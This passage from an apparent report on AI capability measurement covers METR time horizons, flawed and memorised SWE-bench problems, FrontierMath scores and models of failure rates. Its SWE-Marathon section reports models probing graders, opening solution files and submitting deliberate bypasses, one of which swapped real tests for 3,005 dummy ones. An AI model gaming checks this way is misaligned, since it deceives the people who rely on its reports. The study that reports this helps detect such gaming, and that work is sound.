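The growth rate may also depend on who is timed. In the table, the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times varies a great deal but the extra time contractors need does not, as one would expect if they mainly needed it to learn the codebase. Suppose this learning takes 80 minutes for any issue. A 5-minute fix then takes a contractor 85 minutes, and a 4-hour fix takes 320 minutes. A model that progresses from the small fix to the large one improves 48-fold in maintainers' time but less than fourfold in contractors' time. Four issues are too few to establish that the learning time is fixed, but a fixed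 learning time would explain why the SWE-bench labels, which assume some familiarity with the code, give faster growth.

METR's own suite has a milder version of the problem. METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, but when its researchers watched 50 recordings of people at work, they found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time on many tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. That overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are, which would make growth through that range look slower. The doubling times of 70 and 143 days therefore each apply to a particular set of tasks and kind of worker, not to software ability in general.

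### Price as a substitute for time

SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. The price clients paid for a job, which might seem a reasonable substitute for the time it takes a human, did not predict o1's success. This surprised the researchers at METR because the jobs seem to require skills similar to those in METR's own tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

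METR did not explain the result. A task's price may reflect the client's budget or urgency as well as the work involved, so price could be a poor guide to length even if length predicts success. The comparison covers only one model, o1, but it does rule out a "value horizon" in dollars for that model on this benchmark. METR instead recommends reporting the share of the money a model earns, or its plain success rate.

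### How SWE-bench Verified reached its ceiling

The original SWE-bench (2023) takes its problems from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. Each problem has tests that fail until the model fixes the issue, and regression tests that check that the fix doesn't break anything else. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

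In early 2025 the best models solved between 40% and 52% of these issues. The top score reached 74.9% by around August, but only 80.9% six months later. METR's 50% horizon more than tripled over about the same period, between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Either models had almost stopped improving on ordinary GitHub issues, or few fair problems remained for them to solve.

The evidence favours a shortage of fair problems as the explanation. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve because of faults in the tests or the description.

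In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two other bugs. A further 5.1% had various other faults.

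The flawed problems make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, or about 16%. If nobody could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because the benchmark uses fixes that maintainers had accepted. But the tests for an accepted fix may still reject other correct fixes.

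Some models had inside knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description does not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it in about version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so one cannot simply subtract 6.2 points from recent progress, but a six-point gain is too small to interpret.

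OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's ID number alone. This shows that the training data contained at least some of the problems, but not how much of each score depends on memory. Drawing on earlier research, *The Horizon Gap* attributes a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solutions to weak tests or leaked training data.

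Flawed tests lower scores on this benchmark, while exposure to its problems during training raises them, and the net effect probably differs from model to model. Any time horizon calculated from recent scores would include both errors.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks from public and private repositories. When OpenAI checked whether models had been exposed to the tasks in training, it had found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. According to OpenAI, leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

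The scores alone do not show whether that rise is faster than METR's trend. If all the tasks were equally long and the slope were 0.6, as on METR's suite, the horizon would have doubled 4.3 times, or once every 56 days, which is much faster than METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. If the slope were instead 1.4, the rough estimate for LiveCodeBench, the horizon would have doubled 1.9 times, or once every 131 days, which is considerably slower.

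The scores are also in doubt. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, checking models' attempts and records of their failures for signs of flawed tasks. In July 2026, it stopped recommending the benchmark, which it had suggested as a replacement only a few months earlier.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Maintainers of a real project may reject code that passes even a fair test. METR (2026) paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other contribution. The patches addressed 95 issues and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models. METR favoured Claude models because they had led on the benchmark for most of its history. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

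Maintainers can disagree about a good patch, so METR used a baseline. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without telling the maintainers who wrote each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human-written patches. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

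After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, but other patches broke other code or did not fix the issue. The changes were small, with the human fixes in the sample averaging about 17 lines.

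A 24-point drop would leave a model that passes 70% of the tests with a pass rate of 46%. If the tasks were equally long and the slope were 0.6, its horizon would shrink to less than a third of its previous length. The growth rate would not change if every model's horizon shrank by the same proportion.

METR's study shows that test scores overstate how much usable code models produce, but it provides only weak evidence on whether they also overstate how fast models are improving. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant by the usual standard. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

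METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do and thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. Each model had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. Other conditions helped the models, such as METR's instruction to reviewers to overlook missing tests, even though a real project might require them.

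The study also seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but both findings can be true. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found faulty tests, meaning ones that could reject a correct patch, in most of the problems it audited. METR checked only whether the tests had rejected a correct patch in its sample, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. OpenAI had also picked out the problems that o3 kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common.

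### Tasks that take people weeks

As models saturated the older benchmarks, researchers built much longer tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) present 20 projects that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The projects include writing a C compiler in the programming language Rust, building a chat service like Slack, and rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, from a reference of about 216,000 lines. They tested 13 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, five times on each task. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

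Longer tasks also give models more opportunity to cheat. Desai and colleagues examined all 1,300 runs and found that in 13.8% of them the model took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as probing the grading program or opening a file that contained the solution. In 10.2% of runs, it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. On the Kubernetes task, which required at least 3,000 passing tests, one model wrote code that would replace the real tests with 3,005 dummy ones during grading. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses that the researchers identified, so none earned a pass.

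The rate varied widely between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. On a benchmark without such defences, GPT-5.5 could have scored up to 26 points higher with the same engineering ability, and the ranking of the two models might well have reversed. Desai and colleagues list no comparable defences for SWE-bench or SWE-bench Pro. They also cite research that found exploitable grading in more than 15% of the tasks in five command-line benchmarks. If newer models attempt more shortcuts, scores on poorly defended benchmarks could rise faster than ability.

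The low success rates on SWE-Marathon are roughly what METR's curve predicts. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon, like Claude Opus 4.6, should succeed on 26% of 40-hour tasks and 5% of 400-hour tasks. For a 16-hour horizon, the lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview, the figures are 31% and 6%. But the low success rates are also consistent with much longer horizons. If the typical task takes 126 hours (the geometric mean of 40 and 400), a 30% success rate would correspond to a horizon of about 47 hours.

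The comparison is loose for other reasons too. The people who wrote the tasks estimated the human times, and nobody appears to have timed an expert on a complete project. The models had only 2 to 10 hours, and 31% of the 526 failures analyzed came from running out of time. Grading was also all or nothing. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler that passed 778 of the 780 tests it could see, and received no credit. A human engineer with weeks left would presumably have kept working on the two failures.

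MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed, gives models far more time. In each of its 24 tasks, a model must rebuild a real program from scratch and match the original's output. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines, and the models may work on their own for weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a best score of 56% in early July. If that is the share of programs rebuilt, and a typical program would take an engineer two 40-hour weeks, the 50% horizon on this kind of work would be a little over 100 hours.

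That is more than twice the 47 hours from SWE-Marathon, but both estimates could be right. The time limits differ greatly, and the best model on MirrorCode may be newer. The work also differs, because in MirrorCode an existing program determines almost everything the new one should do. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models struggle most when they cannot easily tell whether a solution is correct, and MirrorCode largely removes that difficulty. Some models may also have been trained on the original source code, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

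Measurements from METR's suite become unreliable above 16 hours, so they cannot show which estimate is closer. The new benchmarks also have no growth rate to compare with METR's. SWE-Marathon has results from a single round of testing, and MirrorCode had been running for about two weeks when Epoch AI reported its best score.

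## Reasoning depth with and without written steps

A model working through a long software task writes out much of its reasoning as it goes. It can also reason inside the network before it writes anything, which researchers measure by making it answer immediately. The two kinds of reasoning depth seem to have grown at very different rates, so whether reasoning follows the same trend as task length depends on the kind.

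### Why written reasoning can deepen on its own

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each pass produces one token, a word or part of a word. In the earlier example, a is 7, b is a plus 5, c is twice b, and d is c minus 9. A model that must give d at once has to find b, then c, then d in a single pass, and the layers that work out c need the result from the layers that worked out b. If the model instead writes "b is 12", it can read that result back as text and use the whole stack again to find c.

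*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without written steps, a transformer's number of layers limits how many computations it can do one after another, and that T written steps raise this limit to T. But a few steps add little. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, assuming standard conjectures about computation, a transformer still cannot solve problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

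A developer can therefore deepen written reasoning without adding layers, by training a network to write longer and better chains. Unwritten reasoning deepens only if the network gets more layers or makes better use of those it has. Size seems to help. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether five Qwen-3 models could choose correctly between "a" and "an" before a word they had yet to write, such as "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) consistently succeeded.

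The theory is a poor guide to where real models fail. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that one of these theorems guarantees failure in a small 28-layer model only when the prompt exceeds about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. Kurtulush therefore compared direct answers with written reasoning in three small open models, on tests including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps.

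| Model | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14% | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion parameters | 40% | 94% |

Written steps raised the smaller Qwen model's score by 68 points, while a model more than four times as large raised the direct-answer score by only 17. Direct-answer scores also fell as problems needed more steps, but scores with written steps barely dropped. On MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, written steps added at most 4.6 points. The models may have seen some of those questions in training, so the small gain does not prove that the questions need little reasoning.

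### How long a task models can do without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and 18 co-authors, directly measured the growth of unwritten reasoning. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and other subjects. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The study extends earlier work by co-author Ryan Greenblatt.

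The researchers measured each question's difficulty by the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. They also measured it by the number of tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needs to reach the answer. They gave o3-mini eight attempts at each question, used the shortest successful one, and dropped any question it never solved. For each measure, they fitted the same kind of logistic curve as Kwa and colleagues to find each model's 50% horizon.

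GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. The time horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691, and the token horizon every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571. Ward and colleagues compare the 373 days with a doubling time of 182 days for METR's software tasks, where models can write out their reasoning. They say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

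On the time measure alone, task length and unwritten reasoning could have grown at the same rate since 2019. A doubling time of 373 days means that the unwritten reasoning horizon roughly doubles in a year, but the interval allows 1.4-fold to 4.5-fold growth. That range includes the fourfold growth implied by METR's 182-day doubling time. It also includes the growth implied by the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues reported and the 196 days that METR (2026) obtained for the full series after adding its newer estimates.

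The token measure has a much narrower interval, which excludes all three of METR's figures, but it is probably too narrow because the researchers left out errors in the token counts. Tokens are also comparable with minutes only if questions that take people twice as long need about twice as many tokens. If they needed only 1.5 times as many, a token horizon that doubled every 437 days would correspond to a time horizon that doubled about every 256 days. Ward and colleagues' two doubling times are fairly close, which suggests that tokens grow nearly in proportion to human time.

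The gap is clearer when measured from GPT-4. METR's time horizon grew roughly 200-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Over the same period, a horizon that doubled every 373 days would grow about sevenfold, and one that doubled every 167 days about 80-fold. These two estimates assume that unwritten reasoning improved at a steady pace throughout the series. If it also sped up after 2023, the gap would be smaller.

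### How much the human times matter

Only some of the 43 benchmarks came with data on how long people take to complete the tasks. The researchers ran small trials with people for others and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the rest, after showing it examples of real human times. Models can be poor at estimating these times. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 consistently overestimated how long tasks take.

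As with METR's own tasks, a constant error in these estimates would not change the doubling time. But if Claude overestimated long questions more than short ones, growth would look faster than it is, and the real gap with METR's trend would be larger than it appears.

Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions with measured human times, and the trend stayed roughly the same. When they analysed each subject separately, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than 182 days. Claude's estimates are therefore unlikely to have produced the slow trend, though they may well affect the exact figure.

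The explanation for the gap is harder to check because the tasks being compared differ in more than whether a model can write out its steps. METR's tasks mostly involve working on a computer, where a model can run a program, see an error and try again. Most questions about mathematics or general knowledge offer no such feedback. Part of the faster growth on METR's tasks could come from better use of tools and better recovery from mistakes, which Kwa and colleagues also noticed. Testing the same models on the same questions with and without written steps would separate the effect of writing from these other causes.

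Forcing models to answer briefly may also put newer ones at a disadvantage. Ward and colleagues note that answering immediately may be unfamiliar to models trained to reason in writing, so these models could be capable of more than the tests showed. GPT-2 and GPT-4 had no such training, so the problem would lower newer models' results more than older models' and make growth look too slow. Better recall has the opposite effect, because some questions ask for facts, and a model that remembers more of them gets a longer horizon without reasoning more deeply.

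### Combining facts that a model already knows

Some questions test depth more directly because they need a known number of steps. In what researchers call a two-hop question, a model might be asked to name the capital of the country that won the 2010 men's football World Cup. It must first recall that Spain won and then that Spain's capital is Madrid. Models can often recall each fact separately but still answer the combined question wrongly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) connects this failure to earlier work on the "compositionality gap". Even when a model has found the linking fact, here that Spain won, its later layers often fail to use it.

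In *ImplicitHop* (2026), researchers turned off written reasoning in three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, and asked them questions that required linking facts they knew. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, and no more than 12% once the chain reached four hops. In another test, the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and mixed in with 16 other chains. All three models then got at least 94% right up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two did no better than chance.

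The format of the question matters as much as the number of steps. In tests on artificial networks of linked points, the same three models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same drop. Because a model can manage three steps in one test and usually fail at two in another, no single number describes how many steps it can reason through without writing them down.

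Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains everything they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with prompts that gave three people's birth years and paired each person with someone else born in the same year. The models had to say when one of the other three was born. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Even among models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, only the transformers did better than guessing, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

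*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence of change over time. It tested whether models could find paths through networks without writing intermediate steps. Tiny transformers learned to plan up to three steps ahead and a fine-tuned GPT-4o up to five, while GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The gain from five steps to seven seems small for about two years of progress, and even that gain is uncertain because the two models were prepared differently.

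But a small gain in steps may mean a large gain in task length. If each step in a search offers three choices, a person checking every path has 243 to check at five steps and 2,187 at seven, nine times as many. If each step offers one choice, going from five steps to seven makes the task only 40% longer. Results measured in steps therefore cannot show whether unwritten reasoning grew more slowly than task length. They do show that unwritten reasoning is still shallow, since models with time horizons of hours on software tasks fail at short chains of facts when they cannot write out their steps.

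### What reasoning training added

OpenAI released o1, the first of what developers call reasoning models, in late 2024. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the chain of thought it writes before answering. To measure the gain, Epoch AI estimated how much more computing power GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed in its original training to perform as well.

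The researchers fitted a curve of score against training compute for earlier GPT models, then read off the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. For example, if GPT-4o scored 40% and the curve reached o1's score of 65% at ten times GPT-4o's compute, reasoning training would be worth a tenfold increase in training compute. The estimate was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, it was around tenfold, but individual estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold.

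Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models behind those gains probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on. But they generated many more tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to the longer reasoning.

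All of these figures are rough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had improvements besides reasoning training, which would make the gain look too large. The curve for earlier models makes the gain look too small. Their training methods improved as their compute grew, so the curve overstates the effect of extra compute and underestimates how much would be needed to match o1.

The gains were also uneven. Scores rose by more than five percentage points on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken, but far better at practice problems for the AIME, the American mathematics contest. Models without reasoning training improved only slowly on those problems. This comparison partly supports the explanation by Ward and colleagues, because the models answered the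 same questions. But models without reasoning training can still write out a solution, so the comparison shows the value of learning to reason at length rather than the value of writing out steps.

Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If so, it would have sped up progress on both METR's software tasks and the AIME, but done much less for other kinds of work. A shared jump on those two benchmarks would then be weak evidence of similar gains in skills that are hard to check.

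### Contest mathematics

The clearest growth rate for written reasoning comes from METR's 2025 comparison of domains, which converted scores on mock AIME exams into task lengths and found a doubling time of about three months. The conversion works better for these exams than for some other benchmarks because the slope of the curve stayed much the same from weak models to strong ones. On GPQA Diamond, the slope flattened as scores approached the ceiling.

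The doubling time of about three months still depends on METR's adjustment for questions that people often fail, which widens the exam's range from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. METR based the success rates on a person who scores about 10 out of 15, roughly among the top 250 in the United States. Without the adjustment, progress from the first question to the last over the same period would imply a doubling time of about seven months.

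Choosing different people would also change the result, since the best contestants rarely fail the hardest questions and would need a smaller adjustment. Even a doubling time of seven months is much shorter than the 373 days for reasoning without writing, but close to METR's long-run trend for software. The AIME results therefore show that written reasoning grew quickly, but not whether it grew faster than task length.

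### FrontierMath Tier 4

By 2025, testing the best models required harder mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a problem. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI measured the scores in between.

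| Model | Problem set | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% |

The largest jump, from 38% to about 75%, coincides with a change in the problem set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the researchers corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If no model could get credit for any of those 19 problems before, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. Some of the errors probably didn't make credit impossible, but the corrections must account for part of the jump unless they had no effect on scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares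 two models on the corrected set, so the change in problems can't explain the gap between them.

The testing conditions had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, after models kept reaching the old one. Results also vary between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

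OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, but two of its models scored higher on the problems it could not see. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Access is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in scores up to that point, though these figures do not cover later models.

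A correct answer does not always show deep reasoning, though. QbitAI reports that models had solved only three Tier 4 problems by the launch, and that those solutions relied on correct assumptions the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Models can also run Python code during the test, so a high score reflects tool use as well as written reasoning.

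### Why the rise gives no doubling time

Converting the rise from 5% to 97.6% into task length requires human completion times and a slope. Epoch AI says only that a typical problem takes a researcher several hours and the hardest ones several days. If all the problems took the same time and both scores came from the same set, METR's average slope of 0.6 would mean that the horizon doubled 11 times in 14 months, or once every 38 days. Under the same assumptions, a slope of 1.4, the rough estimate for competitive programming, would mean fewer than five doublings, or one every 88 days. The overall scores don't show which slope is right.

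Scores near the ceiling make this worse, because a single problem can change the horizon greatly. Two of the 43 corrected problems are public, which leaves 41 for testing, and Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. With one more mistake, it would have scored 95.1%, and at a slope of 0.6 its horizon would be less than half as long. If it had solved all 41, the curve would give no finite horizon.

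The score also depends heavily on the choice of problems. QbitAI reports that Astra solved only two of the 68 problems (3%) in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer collection of open mathematical questions that require complete, machine-checkable proofs. A forecaster would conclude that models had almost mastered the subject or had barely started, depending on whether they looked at Tier 4 or the Erdős problems. FrontierMath is good evidence that models now solve much harder problems than they did in 2025, but it cannot show whether that progress was faster or slower than growth in task length.

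### Which kind of depth moves with task length

Progress in written reasoning matches the task-length trend more closely than progress in reasoning without writing. In early 2025, task length on METR's software suite doubled about every four months. The mock AIME results give a doubling time of three to seven months for written reasoning, depending on how one treats questions that people fail. Reasoning without writing took about a year to double on the central estimate. Some of the agreement between written reasoning and task length is expected, because models also write out their reasoning on METR's tasks.

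Unwritten reasoning may still affect how long a task a model can complete, because the network's layers produce each written step. A model that can do more in one pass can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, which suggests this is already happening. The amount a model writes is a poor measure of how deeply it reasons, since a better model may write less on the same problem.

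## Planning and carrying out many steps in a row

A model can fail a long task by choosing the wrong steps or by choosing the right steps and making a mistake in one of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning, which is choosing the steps, from execution, which is carrying them out. For example, an agent booking a flight plans when it decides to compare times, baggage rules and reviews, and executes when it checks these for each flight. Doubling the number of flights makes the task take a person longer but doesn't change the plan.

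METR's time horizon does not separate planning from execution. It could grow because models choose better plans or because they make fewer mistakes in following them. Making fewer mistakes can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can complete while barely changing its score on a test of single steps.

### How step accuracy becomes task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the 50% length:

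n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Step accuracy | 50% length | 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score, which would look like saturation, but it makes the task a model can complete ten times as long. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% adds 25 points but lengthens that task only from one step to about two.

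When mistakes are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. For the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate therefore only has to halve in that time. Sinha and colleagues conclude that flattening scores on short tasks are compatible with exponential growth in task length. Whether the two measures seem to follow the same trend can depend on whether a chart shows the percentage right or the logarithm of the percentage wrong.

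The formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If a model with 99% step accuracy caught and fixed nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand would ruin the task, and its 50% length would rise from 69 steps to 693. A test of single steps would show no improvement. METR's failed runs suggest that newer models recover better from mistakes.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human time instead of steps. He assumed a constant chance of failure in each minute, as METR did for self-driving. A model's chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls h a half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

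Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row. This would explain how a model with an eight-hour horizon can still fail most 16-hour tasks, even if each is just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

Under this rule, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other level of reliability. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number per model instead of two.

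However, METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts a ratio of three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But a ratio above three means that models fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on very long ones. Either the risk of failure falls as a model gets further into a task, or tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

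### Falling risk or unequal tasks

Hamilton (2026) tested the first explanation with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change over time. The chance of success is exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. The risk is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. METR's ratio of four to six corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.8 to 0.6.

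Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026 because of this result. Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that κ was below 1 for every model and had changed little as models improved. Progress had come almost entirely from a lower risk of failure throughout the task.

However, Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve were each the better fit for seven models. The two nearly coincide around 50% success but diverge at high reliability, where Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Kwa and colleagues had already said that they had too little data to measure horizons at success rates such as 95%. METR's curve is therefore of very little use for deciding how long a task to give a model that must be right 99 times in 100.

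In the second explanation, the risk of failure is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose a model has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 160 minutes on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 30 minutes and its 80% horizon about 7 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, well within METR's range. The risk seems to fall only because most of the long tasks the model completes are of the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. He also suggested that a mixture of more and less able people could explain why humans do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts.

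*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the example applies more generally. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks can produce METR's logistic curve exactly, even if the risk of failure is constant within each task and differs only between tasks. A risk that rises within each task can produce it too. The four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons is therefore no evidence that models recover from mistakes during a task.

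Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish between the explanations. If the risk of failure is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a similar two-hour task once, since both require two hours without a failure. If the risk falls during a task, completing the two-hour task is more likely, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in the first hour of a new attempt. The comparison works even when tasks differ in difficulty, if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

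In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose repeated runs clearly showed a falling risk, and found signs of a rising risk for the five leading models in METR's older release. In the newer release, the signs of a rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. That finding also depends on the assumption that a long task is like a short one continued, which can't be tested with METR's data. The risk could therefore be constant or rising, and the evidence that it falls is weak.

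There is better evidence for differences between tasks. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. GPT-5's results were also consistent on most tasks near its horizon, whereas six independent attempts with a 50% chance of success each would all end the same way only 3% of the time. Success seems to depend more on whether the model can do the task than on chance from minute to minute.

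Researchers dispute the size of these differences. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks pull the average down. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in estimated human times for differences in difficulty. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months was close to METR's, so the dispute is much more about how reliable models are at a given task length than about how fast they are improving.

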